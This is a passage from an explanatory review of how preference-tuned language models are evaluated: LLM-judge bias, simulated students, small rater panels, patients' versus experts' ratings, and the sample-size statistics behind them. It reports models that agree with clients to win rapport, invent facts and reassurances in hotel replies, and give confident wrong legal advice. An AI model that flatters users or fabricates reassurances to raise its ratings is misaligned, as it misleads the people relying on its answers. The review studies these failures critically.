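For copies of Mistral 7B trained on data from GPT-4o and Gemini, the score was 23.6%. In the symmetrical case, a copy would win 62% of comparisons under one judge and 38% under the other, so the choice of judge would decide which copy appeared better. The score for GPT-4o and Llama, however, was about zero. When the judges were closely related to the data generators, rather than the same models, the score fell to 8.9%, and with more distantly related judges it was 2.8%. The bias tended to be larger for subjective questions than for those with a definite answer, which is a concern for fields like counseling.

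The judges couldn't reliably identify replies from the models they had trained, so asking a judge whether it is biased would not help much. A small classifier could tell those models apart with 82% accuracy, which suggests they had inherited recognizable patterns. When Li and colleagues had another model rewrite the answers to remove stylistic differences, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell by about half.

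The score also depended on the training method: it was 23.6% after SFT but only 5.2% after DPO. In the DPO experiment, however, the large models only chose between existing answers. In the remediation project, GPT-5 wrote the preferred answers and most of the new SFT examples, and Scarlatos and colleagues trained their tutor to imitate GPT-4o before GPT-4o graded it. The lower DPO figure may therefore understate the risk in these projects. PEARL's outside judge, Gemini-3.1-Pro, isn't fully independent either, because the closely related Gemini-3-Pro labeled the data for PEARL's reward model. The judge still ranked PEARL below GPT-5.1, but any leakage could have inflated PEARL's gain over the base model.

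### Separate models and a hidden cost

*Rolling With Resistance* (Chen, Shen and Tang, 2026) used models from three families to generate answers, label them for training and judge the results. It also studied motivational interviewing, specifically how a counselor responds when a client argues against change. A counselor can go wrong by giving in or by lecturing. A good response keeps the possibility of change open and respects the client's right to decide.

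The researchers therefore measured persistence toward the goal and rapport separately. When they used DPO to train Qwen3-8B to avoid confrontation, the judge preferred the tuned model's replies to the original's 61% of the time for rapport, but only 40% for persistence. If they had measured only rapport, they would have reported a success. Persistence fell with all three base models they tested, while rapport improved with two.

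In one example, a client says he doesn't drink a lot of beers in a row, only five or six over the evening. The original model replies that this can still be binge drinking and asks how he feels about that. The tuned model says he has a good point. A client might well enjoy the tuned model's reply more, even if he came to the session because he wanted to drink less.

A written instruction to respect the client's position worked better than this training. Without any tuning, it raised the preference rate for rapport to 81%, while the rate for persistence was 45%, which is not clearly different from no change. The researchers conclude that the training caused the loss of persistence, and that rapport can increase without that loss.

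The study used different models to judge replies and to label the training data, but both applied the same two criteria for good counseling. Three people with counseling training checked the scores. They agreed poorly with each other on persistence (average weighted kappa 0.13) and better on rapport (0.42). In direct comparisons between two replies, their majority choice matched the judge's in 76% of decided cases for persistence and 71% for rapport. Chen and colleagues included no clients and scored single replies rather than whole sessions, where a reply that looks like giving in may be a sensible concession.

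### What simulation is good for

Simulation is most convincing when it exposes a failure. If a medical chatbot recommends ten times the correct dose to a simulated patient, the dose would be just as wrong for a real one. Developers can try thousands of such conversations, including rare and dangerous ones, without putting anyone at risk. A conversation that goes well is weaker evidence, because a real patient might have reacted differently.

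Simulation can also help researchers choose what to test with people. A company with twenty versions of a tutor can't try them all in schools, but it could use simulated students to find the most promising two. The simulator only has to rank the versions well enough that a good one gets tested in schools, not predict how much students will learn from each.

*Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which has the same lead author as the 2025 tutor study, compared simulated students with middle school students in real online math tutoring. Models that were only instructed to act like a student gave too many correct answers. When the real student made an error, these models made the same one only 1 to 3% of the time. Models trained on real dialogues did so 5 to 8% of the time, and even a model that had seen a summary of the student's behavior did so only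 19% of the time.

Nobody can predict every mistake a student will make, so even a perfect simulator would score well below 100%. But an AI tutor needs practice with the kinds of errors students really make. If its simulated students rarely add the denominators of two fractions, it may never learn to correct that mistake. Scarlatos and colleagues suggest using simulation for purposes such as practice for human tutors, but recommend thorough tests with real students before anyone deploys an AI tutor widely.

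### What would validate a simulator

Researchers often validate a simulator by checking whether it seems human. *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction* (2025) reports that experts in a blind comparison picked its simulated student's replies 41.7% of the time, almost as often as a real student's (42.1%). In PEARL's version of this test, experts told the real student from the simulated one 61.8% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

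These tests show that single replies look realistic, but not whether the simulator responds to teaching as students do. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* warns that a simulator can sound realistic and still react unrealistically to an intervention. For example, a simulated student might hesitate and misspell words convincingly but understand fractions as soon as the tutor offers any hint, which would make every tutor appear to teach well.

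*StudentSim* (2026) goes further by training a simulator on each learner's own records and testing it on held-out records from the same learner. It also scores whether the simulated student answers correctly after guidance from a tutor. The paper leaves it to controlled studies to determine whether the real student would have done the same.

Such a study would randomly assign real students to different tutors and check whether the simulator predicts the difference in results. Suppose 60% of students solve a new problem after working with tutor A and 50% after working with tutor B. A simulator that predicts 80% and 70% overestimates both rates but can still help choose between the tutors. One that predicts 55% for both is closer to the real figures but useless for that choice.

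Researchers would also have to repeat the check after training a model against the simulator, because training may have produced replies that work only on simulated students. The result also may not hold for other recipients. In a trial of medical advice, simulated users did not reproduce real users' results, so a simulator that predicts how 12-year-olds respond to a math tutor would need a new test before anyone relied on it for adults seeking help with chest pain.

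## Small panels of human raters

Many researchers also ask people to grade a model's answers. A person can notice that a reply is rude or misses the point of a question, and her grade doesn't come from the scorer used to train the model. But most panels are small, and their members usually don't need the answers they grade. The results can mislead if the panel makes too few judgments, or if its members want different things from an answer than the people who receive it.

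### Who the raters are

The best data on rater panels come from healthcare. Tam, Sivarajkumar and colleagues (2024), in *A framework for human evaluation of large language models in healthcare*, reviewed 142 studies in which people evaluated language models. Most of the studies had people rate 100 outputs or fewer. Studies of clinical decision support, where mistakes can be especially dangerous, had a median of just two raters. Only 29% of the studies reported blinding raters to whether a person or a model had written an answer, and 56% gave no information about blinding. Few measured agreement between raters, with five using Cohen's kappa.

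A newer review, *The Reliability of Human Evaluation of Large Language Models in Health Care* (Yang, Ko and Woo, 2026), also found small panels among the 71 studies it covered, which date from 2023 to mid-2025. At least 47 studies had five raters or fewer, including 22 with only one or two. In 51 of the 71, all the raters were clinicians from a single specialty.

The review does not count patients or laypeople separately. It groups them with caregivers, researchers and students as nonclinicians. Nine studies combined clinicians with nonclinicians, so at most 13% of all the studies had a mixed panel that included a patient or layperson. All nine concerned public health, which in this review includes patient education and health information for the public. None of the 26 studies of clinical uses had a mixed panel. Three other studies used only nonclinicians, such as anatomists or researchers.

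Clinicians often judged qualities that patients may be better placed to judge. In 20 of the public health studies, raters assessed whether the answers were understandable, and in 14 of those, every rater was a clinician from one specialty. Yang and colleagues criticize this kind of mismatch between what raters know and what they rate.

These figures describe studies of existing chatbots, and nearly all of those studies tested ChatGPT. The reviewers excluded papers that focused on optimizing or developing models, so most papers on preference tuning would not have qualified. Panels in preference-tuning papers may be larger or smaller on average.

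### Replies to hotel reviews

Wang and Ge recruited three people who had stayed in hotels to rate replies to hotel reviews. These raters resemble the recipients of such replies more closely than hotel managers would. The study also shows how the training data, the rating criteria and the final claim can match too closely.

The researchers tuned Llama 2 70B Chat, an open model, on 1,000 negative and 200 positive reviews from TripAdvisor. In each preference pair, the hotel manager's real reply was the preferred answer, and GPT-4 wrote the rejected one. For negative reviews, GPT-4's instructions came from justice theory, which divides complaints into three kinds:

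- unfair outcomes, such as a worse room than the guest paid for
- unfair procedures, such as slow repairs or rigid rules
- unfair treatment by staff, such as rudeness or indifference

An earlier study of managers' replies suggested that complaints about procedures mainly need "rational" elements, such as explanations and compensation, while complaints about treatment mainly need "emotional" elements, such as apologies and empathy. GPT-4 therefore wrote rejected replies with the opposite balance. If a guest complained that nobody came to fix the shower, the rejected reply might contain two kinds of emotional element and only one kind of rational element. Wang and Ge filtered out poor replies by managers, but they didn't select the preferred replies for the recommended balance.

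They used a similar theory for positive reviews. If a guest only listed the hotel's good features, the better reply under this theory was a standard thank-you, because a tailored reply might sound like advertising. GPT-4 wrote a tailored reply to serve as the rejected answer.

The clearest improvement was a drop in invented facts. Managers' replies contain details that nobody could learn from the review, such as that the hotel was fully booked or that a suite has two smoke alarms. A model trained only on reviews and replies learns to include such details and has to make them up. Wang and Ge therefore had GPT-4 extract the details from each manager's reply and added them to the prompt during training, so the model could learn to use details from the prompt instead of inventing them. In testing, the model received only the review.

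Three annotators checked the tuned model's replies to 40 negative reviews and found an average of 0.067 invented facts per reply, compared with 5.825 for a version trained without the extra details. One reply from that version invented a manager's name, a phone number and a \$5 million renovation. The extra details evidently solved a problem that the training had created. The annotators didn't check GPT-4's replies, so the count can't show that the tuned model invents fewer facts than GPT-4.

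The count also seems to leave out reassurances. The paper's example of a reply with no invented facts is addressed to a guest who had called the front desk and the general manager without getting a response. The reply includes the sentence "I can assure you that this is not typical", a claim for which the model had no basis.

For the main comparison, the raters saw two unlabeled replies to each review in random order. One came from the tuned model and the other from an April 2024 version of GPT-4. The raters judged replies to 200 negative and 50 positive reviews. For 3,000 reviews, the researchers also calculated how similar each model's replies were to the managers'.

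| Measure | Negative reviews | Positive reviews |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1, tuned model | 0.209 | 0.386 |
| BERTScore F1, GPT-4 | 0.178 | 0.285 |
| Relative gain in BERTScore F1 | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| Raters preferred the tuned model | 71.8% | 32.0% |
| Raters called it a tie | 21.0% | 45.3% |
| Raters preferred GPT-4 | 7.2% | 22.7% |

The gain in similarity was twice as large on positive reviews, but there the raters only slightly preferred the tuned model. A plausible reason is that managers often answer praise with stock phrases. A model can raise its BERTScore by learning those phrases, but a reader has little reason to prefer them to GPT-4's.

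On negative reviews, the raters' preference was strong. But three of the four questions they answered came from the theory behind the training pairs. They judged separately which reply dealt better with any unfair outcome, procedure or treatment the review complained of. The figures in the table come from the fourth question, about overall quality, which depends less on the theory. Still, the other questions may have led the raters to look for the qualities recommended in the theory.

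The theory can't explain the whole preference. When guests complained mainly about procedures, only 22% of the tuned model's replies had the recommended balance, compared with 2% of GPT-4's. Length may also have mattered. For training, Wang and Ge chose managers' longest replies to negative reviews, up to 400 words. In all three comparisons the paper prints for negative reviews, the tuned model's reply is longer than GPT-4's. Raters may have seen a long reply as a sign of effort, and guests might too.

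The paper concludes that the method can "significantly enhance user satisfaction", but the researchers didn't ask any of the guests who had complained. One of those guests left a hotel in Banff early because smoke from the lobby fireplace had filled his room. He wrote that when he complained, the management said most people like the smoke. The tuned model's reply expresses regret that the hotel "did not have an opportunity to address your concerns while you were here". A rater comparing two long replies could overlook this sentence, but the guest would know it was false.

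The raters' opinions are more relevant to people who read reviews before they book. These readers weren't at the hotel either, and a thoughtful reply may win them over even if it annoys the guest who complained. Wang and Ge leave field experiments with real customers to future work.

### Specialists as writers and raters

In *Blinded Multi-Rater Comparative Evaluation of a Large Language Model and Clinician-Authored Responses*, Guo, Lai and colleagues (2026) had six senior diabetes specialists in Britain answer 144 questions that patients might ask about their glucose readings. The readings were real, but the researchers had invented the patients' stories. A system based on GPT-5.1 answered the same questions. It used detailed instructions and a collection of guidelines but no fine-tuning, so the study isn't evidence about preference tuning, but it does show in detail how a careful expert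 panel behaves.

Three of the specialists rated each answer from 1 to 5 on six qualities. They saw no labels and never rated their own answers. The model's answers averaged 4.37 and the specialists' 3.58, with the largest gap in empathy. Several of the specialists were coauthors of the paper, but this is unlikely to have made them favor the model over their colleagues.

The raters identified the source correctly in 80.7% of the ratings, even though the labels were hidden. The model's answers averaged 211 words and the specialists' 73, although the researchers had suggested 150 to 250. Guo and colleagues found no sign that length explained the difference in overall scores. But only one of the six specialists wrote answers nearly as long as the model's on average, so the data contain few comparisons between answers of similar length.

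The researchers measured agreement between raters with the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between raters or chance. For a single rater's overall score it was only 0.27, and among the specialists' answers alone it was 0.05. The raters therefore largely agreed that the model's answers were better than the specialists', but hardly agreed on which of the specialists' answers were better than others.

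Agreement was lowest on clinical accuracy, at 0.09, even though accuracy is the main reason to recruit experts. This may be partly because most accuracy scores were high, which left few differences to agree on. The raters' written comments were more informative. Raters flagged a major safety concern in 0.7% of ratings for both sources, but 20 of their 23 comments on safety were about the model. Thirteen of these dealt with the National Health Service's weight criteria for GLP-1 drugs, a problem few patients would have noticed.

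The specialists rated the model's answers 4.37 for empathy and their colleagues' answers 3.30. No patient rated any of the answers, although a patient could have said whether an answer was comforting. The physicians in the infertility study likewise chose between treatment plans without the patients' opinions.

### How many comparisons a panel needs

Suppose a rater compares answers to 50 questions and prefers the tuned model's answer 30 times. The win rate $p$ is 60%, but another 50 questions might give a different result. With $n$ independent comparisons, an approximate 95% confidence interval is

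$$p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The interval runs from about 46% to 74%, so the tuned model might be slightly worse than the old one or might win nearly three quarters of the time.

Researchers can calculate in advance how many comparisons they need. The power of a study is the probability that it will detect a real difference of a given size. To distinguish a true win rate $p$ from 50% with 80% power, at the usual 5% significance level, they need about

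$$n = \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{p(1-p)}}{p - 0.5}\right)^2$$

This gives 194 independent comparisons for a true win rate of 60% and about 780 for 55%. If ties don't count and raters call 45% of comparisons a tie, as they did for the positive hotel reviews, researchers need about 355 comparisons to get 194 with a winner.

A study with 50 comparisons would detect a true win rate of 60% less than a third of the time, because it would reach statistical significance only if the observed win rate was 64% or higher. Significant results from such small studies therefore tend to exaggerate the improvement. If researchers publish mainly their successes, readers will see the exaggerated figures more often than the accurate ones.

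Detecting a large difference takes far fewer comparisons. On the negative hotel reviews, the tuned model led GPT-4 by 64.6 percentage points. Even if we count each of the 200 reviews only once, the 95% interval for this lead runs from about 56 to 73 points.

On the positive reviews, the three raters preferred the tuned model in 48 of 150 judgments and GPT-4 in 34, and the other 68 were ties. If all 150 were independent, the interval for the tuned model's lead would run from −2 to 21 percentage points. The data are therefore also consistent with no difference, although Wang and Ge say the results confirm that their model is better.

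### Several judgments of the same conversation

These calculations assume that each comparison provides new information. Five replies from one tutoring session don't meet this condition. If the tutor misreads the problem at the start, all five replies may be worse, and a rater who dislikes the tutor's tone will probably dislike it in all of them.

Let $m$ be the number of judgments per conversation and $\rho$ the correlation between judgments of the same conversation. Then $n$ judgments contain about as much information as this many independent ones:

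$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m - 1)\rho}$$

The two students who checked the math tutor rated 50 turns from 10 dialogues. If we assume a correlation of 0.3 between ratings within the same dialogue, the 50 turns are equivalent to about 23 independent ones. A win rate of 60% would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 40% to 80%.

Rating more turns from the same dialogues would help very little. If ratings within a dialogue have a correlation of 0.3, ten dialogues can never count as more than 33 independent turns, even if the raters grade hundreds. Fifty turns from fifty dialogues would count as 50 independent turns. The raters would have to read more background for each turn, but their ratings would show much more about how the tutor deals with different students.

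Published confidence intervals are often too narrow because a standard statistical test treats 50 turns as independent unless the researcher specifies which ones belong together.

### Cronbach's alpha

Wang and Ge support their raters' judgments with Cronbach's alpha, a different statistic from Krippendorff's alpha. They report that it was above 0.7 on every question about the negative reviews, and they call 0.7 the acceptable threshold. For $k$ raters whose scores vary equally and have an average correlation of $r$,

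$$\alpha = \frac{kr}{1 + (k - 1)r}$$

With three raters, an average correlation of 0.44 is enough for an alpha of 0.7. If two raters each choose the tuned model's reply half the time, a correlation of 0.44 means that they choose the same reply for 72% of the reviews, compared with 50% by chance, and disagree on the other 28%.

Alpha also rises with the number of raters, because it measures how reliable the raters' average is, and an average of ten opinions is steadier than an average of three. With ten raters, an average correlation of 0.19 would be enough to reach 0.7. Readers therefore can't interpret an alpha without knowing the size of the panel.

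Guo and colleagues reported reliability in their diabetes study both for one rater and for the average of three. Averaging raised the overall figure from 0.27 to 0.53, as the formula predicts, and the figure for clinical accuracy from 0.09 to 0.22. If they had published only the higher figures, readers might not have realized how little two specialists agreed.

Cronbach's alpha, like rank correlation, is not affected by constant differences between raters, so a high value doesn't show that they would approve the same replies for sending. The intraclass correlation in the diabetes study accounts for these differences.

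The raters' disagreement rate is easier to understand than these coefficients. In the comparison with GPT-4, Wang and Ge counted 204 disagreements on the negative reviews. There were 200 reviews with four questions each, so the raters disagreed on at least a quarter of the questions they answered.

Correlation between raters also reduces the effective sample size, because several people's judgments of one review, like several judgments of one conversation, are not independent. If the hotel raters' judgments of positive reviews had a correlation of 0.44, the 150 judgments would count as about 80 independent ones, and the interval for the tuned model's lead would widen to between −7 and 25 points.

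### More answers or more people

Even a correct interval for these studies covers only part of the uncertainty. With 200 negative reviews, Wang and Ge can estimate quite precisely how the same three people would judge more reviews, but not how much other guests would differ from those three.

If a quarter of hotel guests dislike long, apologetic replies, a panel of three randomly chosen guests has a 42% chance of including none of them, no matter how many reviews the panel reads. With ten guests, the chance falls to about 6%. Real panels are rarely random, so the risk may be higher. Three friends recruited from the same university department, for example, may all like the same style.

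Researchers with a limited budget have to choose between testing more answers and recruiting more raters. Tam and colleagues found that healthcare studies with more raters tended to evaluate fewer outputs. The 600 judgments that three people made on the 200 negative reviews could also have come from 100 people judging six reviews each.

Whether it is better to use a few raters or many depends on the question. It makes sense to have a few specialists check many answers when testing whether a model gives correct advice about insulin, because whether a dose is correct doesn't depend on who rates it. A small group also has time to discuss the cases they disagree on. It makes more sense to ask many guests about a few replies each when testing which style of reply guests prefer.

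Online platforms make large panels affordable. In one study that Tam and colleagues describe, paid workers rated how easy 2,995 sentences were to read, with seven ratings per sentence. But the researchers had little control over the workers' reading age or command of the language. Online workers may also have no personal interest in the answers. A hundred of them would still have to imagine how a guest with smoke in his room might feel, unless researchers recruited guests who had made such complaints.

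## Asking patients, clients, students and customers

Researchers can avoid some of this guesswork by showing a model's answers to the people who would receive them. Most of the studies below are from medicine, and one is from law. The main ones used existing models or answers the researchers scripted, so none tests preference tuning for a field, but they show how far researchers could rely on recipients' ratings in such a test.

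### Patients and doctors on the same answers

In *Can "AI" be a Doctor?*, Barone, Di Serio and colleagues (2026) had patients and medical professionals rate answers to medical questions from 1 to 5, without telling them whether a physician or a model had written each one. The professionals gave the physicians' answers 5.00 for accuracy, but patients gave them 2.50 for trust and 2.10 for ease of understanding.

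However, these "physician answers" were explanations from US government health websites, not replies to individual patients. Patients in the study also rated doctors' replies from an online consultation service, giving them 4.60 for trust and 4.70 for ease of understanding. Simpler language doesn't seem to explain the difference. The Flesch-Kincaid formula, which uses word and sentence length to estimate the US school grade a reader needs, gives 11.5 for the website text and 12.5 for the doctors' replies. Patients may find it easier to follow an answer about one person's problem than a general description of a disease.

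The clearer disagreement between patients and experts concerns the answers that models wrote for the consultation service:

| Answer | Accuracy (experts) | Trust (patients) | Ease of understanding (patients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own reply | 5.00 | 4.60 | 4.70 |
| Doctor's reply, rewritten by GPT-5 | 3.00 | 4.95 | 4.98 |
| GPT-5, told to use simple language | 3.50 | 4.85 | 4.90 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, told to use simple language | 1.50 | 4.75 | 4.85 |

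Patients trusted Claude's simple answers slightly more than the doctors' replies, although the experts gave the simple answers 1.50 for accuracy. Claude's answers had scored 5.00 when it was told to use a formal, scientific tone. If the experts were right, patients didn't notice that the simpler answers were much less accurate.

But the evidence is weak. The paper doesn't report how many patients took part or how the researchers defined a patient. Most of the experts' results are consistent with averaging only two scores. GPT-5's rewrites averaged 3.00 for accuracy with a standard deviation of 2.83, which a 1 and a 5 would produce, so one expert may have found the accuracy very poor and the other perfect. Another of the experts' results, an average of 4.00 with the same standard deviation, is impossible on a five-point scale.

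*A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (Tan, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence. Its primary outcome was patients' ratings, and its secondary outcome was clinicians' ratings. The researchers randomly assigned people who wanted to prepare for a medical appointment to different chatbots, and the analysis included conversations with 802 American adults. All the chatbots ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash and differed only in their instructions. The control chatbot's instructions were brief, while the structured chatbots were told to ask about the patient's situation, explain what to expect and suggest questions for the doctor. Patients filled in a survey after 460 of the conversations, and three clinicians, who didn't know how the study worked, reviewed 272.

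| Share of conversations | Structured chatbots | Control chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Patient felt prepared | 73.8% | 57.0% |
| Patient was satisfied | 74.0% | 62.0% |
| Clinician found every step comprehensive | 67.2% | 50.6% |
| Clinician found every step safe | 93.7% | 96.4% |

Patients and clinicians both favored the structured chatbots, though the small difference in safety was not statistically significant. But none of the patients' ratings correlated significantly with any of the clinicians' ratings, so the two groups did not clearly agree on which conversations were better. Tan and colleagues conclude that satisfaction is not a proxy for clinical quality.

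The two kinds of rating may still be related. Only one clinician rated each conversation, so that person's taste could have hidden a connection. Clinicians also found more than 90% of the conversations safe, which left little variation for patients' ratings to match. And the researchers tested for correlations stronger than 0.3, so they could have missed a weaker one. Still, a hospital couldn't rely on patients' satisfaction scores to find the few conversations in which a chatbot gave unsafe advice.

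Two other studies found similar mismatches. In *Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages*, people who had not asked the questions themselves were most satisfied with a model's cardiology replies, while clinicians rated its endocrinology replies highest for information and empathy. In *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their visit to the doctor, while the physicians found them better prepared. The paper suggests that doctors may be less polite to patients who act more knowledgeable, in which case the low ratings would mainly reflect the doctors' behavior rather than the chatbot's quality.

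### Choosing between a model and a professional

In *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (Zhou, Hoda and Ling, 2026), 275 Australians read part of a simulated consultation between a doctor and a woman caring for her grandmother, who has severe dementia. They also read two summaries of the consultation, one written by a general practitioner and the other by GPT-4 from a short instruction. Without knowing which was which, 70.9% said they would prefer to receive GPT-4's summary, and 61.8% found it more empathetic.

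Participants judged empathy mainly by the wording. Some liked that GPT-4's summary used people's names. One pointed out that the grandmother "has" dementia in GPT-4's summary but "suffers from" it in the doctor's. A doctor checking the summaries for accuracy could easily overlook this difference.

With 275 participants, the 95% confidence interval for the 70.9% is about 66% to 76%. But everyone compared the same two texts, so the interval applies only to how other Australians might judge this pair, and not to how often they would prefer GPT-4's summaries to doctors' in general.

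*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory panel at Duke University's health system. Participants read replies to three invented messages, about a prescription refill, a side effect and a scan that showed possible cancer. Physicians wrote some of the replies and GPT-3.5 wrote the others. On a five-point scale, participants rated GPT-3.5's replies 0.30 points higher than the physicians' for satisfaction and 0.43 points higher for feeling cared for.

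Physicians had checked GPT-3.5's replies for accuracy and changed them only slightly, so patients were mainly comparing other qualities. The physicians' check was sensible, because it let patients choose the reply they liked without having to detect medical errors. GPT-3.5's replies tended to be longer and more detailed than the physicians'.

People also liked a model's legal advice when no lawyer had corrected it. *Objection Overruled! Lay People can Distinguish Large Language Models from Lawyers* (Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues, 2024) collected answers to 18 questions about British traffic, planning and property law. An ordinary version of ChatGPT-4o answered every question, and a different lawyer answered the questions in each field. Members of the public then rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on the advice. When they didn't know the source, they gave the model an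 average of 7.23 and the lawyers 6.74. A second group gave averages of 7.08 and 6.82.

### Errors that readers miss

One of the legal questions came from someone building a metal fence. The council had refused planning permission and insisted on plain timber. ChatGPT-4o accepted that the fence broke the rules and advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer explained that a fence within the height limits needs no planning permission, whatever its material or color, except in special cases such as listed buildings and conservation areas. A homeowner who followed the model's advice might give up a fence that the law allows.

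In another case, a driver's son asked about a ticket under a "Road Traffic Offenses law". The model discussed this law as if it existed, while the lawyer worked out which act the ticket probably referred to and gave the maximum fine. Someone who doesn't know the law would have no reason to doubt the model's version. The ratings measured willingness to act rather than correctness, so they don't show how often participants preferred the worse advice.

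*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (2026) reports that there is no empirical evidence on the quality of chatbots' legal advice in ordinary use either. The paper also describes harm caused by unverified advice from people who aren't lawyers. Some immigrants who relied on it missed the deadline for legal residency.

*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) tested more directly whether laypeople can detect poor medical answers. Four physicians rated the accuracy of 150 answers by GPT-3, a much older model. In one experiment, 96 people then judged a mix of accurate GPT-3 answers, less accurate ones and doctors' answers, without knowing the source of each.

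| Answers | Participants who called them valid | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 |
| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 |

The participants rated the less accurate answers slightly below the accurate ones, but trusted them about as much as the doctors' answers. They said they would be about equally likely to follow each of the three kinds of answer.

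However, a "low accuracy" answer wasn't necessarily wrong, because an answer could fall into this group if three physicians said "maybe" and the fourth said "yes". The physicians apparently also knew that a model had written the answers, which may have made them stricter. When other physicians rated GPT-3's and the doctors' answers without knowing the source, they found no significant difference in accuracy. Current models make fewer errors than GPT-3, but patients have no more medical training than before, so they may still miss those that remain.

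### Answers that people want to hear

People can also prefer a wrong answer because it matches what they expect. *Designing Medical Chatbots where Accuracy and Acceptability are in Conflict* (Raghunath, Thies and Jain, 2026) studied this in Bangalore, where patients are used to doctors who overprescribe. It used scripted conversations with two chatbots about a cold, a small child's diarrhea and a tension headache. Both chatbots gave the correct diagnosis, but one then followed medical guidelines while the other recommended unnecessary treatment, such as antibiotics for the cold.

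Of 100 adults, 54% chose the unnecessary treatment in at least two of the three cases. This is too close to half to show that most people prefer it, but the difference by education was large. Among people with a university degree, 64% mostly chose the correct advice, compared with 28% of those with no education beyond school. Many participants thought advice to rest was not a treatment. One said he didn't need a doctor for that, since "we can take rest by ourselves". Only two of the 100 explained their choice by saying antibiotics don't work against viruses.

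The researchers then added a sentence of explanation to the correct advice, for example that antibiotics treat bacterial infections and not colds. In a new group of 100 people, 85% chose the correct advice most of the time. The explanation helped people make a better choice, but it didn't necessarily make them better at detecting errors. Raghunath and colleagues never added an explanation to the wrong advice. A language model can easily write a plausible reason for either treatment, and a confident explanation of the wrong advice might have been just as persuasive.

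People who notice that an answer is trying to please may still prefer it. In *When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), teachers, coaches, counselors and others who give advice for a living compared replies to Reddit posts about self-discipline. They found GPT-4o's replies slightly more focused on pleasing the person than GPT-5's, but preferred GPT-4o on every other measure, including how effective the advice was likely to be. GPT-4o's advice may have been better, but the study did not measure whether either model's advice worked, and the raters had not asked for the advice themselves.

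The danger for developers is that a model can raise its satisfaction ratings by agreeing with people. The counselor tuned to avoid confrontation similarly gained rapport but became less persistent.

### Expectations and labels

Ratings also depend on what people have heard about a model before they use it. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* (Morabito, McDonald and colleagues, 2026), 162 people each worked with one of six GPT or Claude models. Each person first read a page that described the model accurately, as a more capable one, or as a less capable one. They then tried to recreate an image, wrote a message about a sales job and invented funny acronyms.

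Before using the model, people who had read an exaggerated description of it rated its intelligence at 5.46 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.79 for those who had read an unflattering one. The gap narrowed but didn't close after they used the model. The quality of their work depended on which model they actually used, not on the description.

Morabito and colleagues also examined what changed people's opinions during the session. People raised their ratings significantly more if they felt the model had met or exceeded their expectations, but not if they had done better work. For each standard deviation increase in how well the model met a person's expectations, their rating rose by about half a standard deviation.

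This second finding is less surprising than it sounds, because someone who says a model exceeded expectations will almost certainly think better of it. GPT-5 also assigned the quality scores, which had a correlation of only about 0.3 with human scores, no higher than the correlation between the human raters. Scores this imprecise could hide some of the connection between good work and good ratings. The effect of the description is more convincing, because the researchers assigned the descriptions at random.

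If a hospital announces that its new chatbot has learned from the hospital's best doctors, patients may rate it higher than the old one even when its answers are no better. Morabito and colleagues recommend hiding a model's identity from the people who rate it, or measuring and accounting for their expectations.

Labels had a similar effect in the studies of legal advice and patient messages. When Schneiders and colleagues told participants who had written the advice, the model's lead over the lawyers shrank from 0.49 points to 0.12 and was no longer statistically significant. In Cavalier and colleagues' survey, replies labeled as AI-written scored 0.13 points lower for satisfaction than those labeled as human-written, regardless of who had written them. With truthful labels, GPT-3.5's lead would have shrunk from 0.30 points to about 0.17.

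Hiding the source of an answer doesn't always keep people from guessing it. In a third experiment on the legal advice, participants told the model's answers from the lawyers' more often than expected by chance. Labels also affect experts. The physicians in the GPT-3 study who knew which answers came from a model rated those answers lower for accuracy, strength and completeness.

### What recipients can judge

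Recipients are the best judges of whether an answer treats them with respect, as the comments on "suffers from" illustrate. They also know whether it suits their aims and circumstances. The chatbot advised one participant in Bangalore to spend two days away from the office, but the participant wanted medication instead because of "other pressures". A doctor would still be right not to prescribe it, but could give more practical advice after hearing about the job.

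Clarity is harder to judge. Patients know when they are confused, so a low rating is good evidence of a problem, but a high rating is weaker evidence that the answer was clear, because a patient may have misunderstood it without noticing. For example, someone who reads that a cancer test was "positive" might be quite sure that this is good news.

Recipients can check facts about themselves better than most experts can. In the Australian survey, the doctor's summary spells Camila's name "Camilla" and gives her age as 23. A real Camila would notice the misspelling and know whether the age was right.

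But it usually takes an expert to judge whether a drug is safe, whether a law applies or whether an answer leaves out a warning. Many people know they lack this expertise. In the Australian survey, 75.6% agreed that AI tools may omit or misrepresent important information, and 88.0% said they would be more comfortable if their doctor reviewed a summary before they received it.

The same distinction should apply in education. A student can say when a tutor is patronizing or a hint makes no sense, but she is less able to judge how much she has learned.

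Customers can judge more of the result, since they know whether a replacement arrived. But a satisfaction score also reflects the company's rules and depends on when the company asks. A customer may give a chatbot one star for correctly saying that the return period is over. If the chatbot wrongly promises a refund, the customer may give it five stars at the end of the chat and find out a week later that no money is coming.

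## What happens to recipients: trials and deployments

To learn whether an answer helped, researchers have to find out what happened after the recipient read it, such as whether she went to the hospital, got her refund or passed the exam. The best evidence comes from randomized trials, which assign people by chance to use a model or not. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average, so if their results differ by more than luck can explain, the cause must be something only one group received. In every trial below, the groups differed in more than preference tuning, which limits what the trials can show about the tuning itself.

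### Members of the public with medical chatbots

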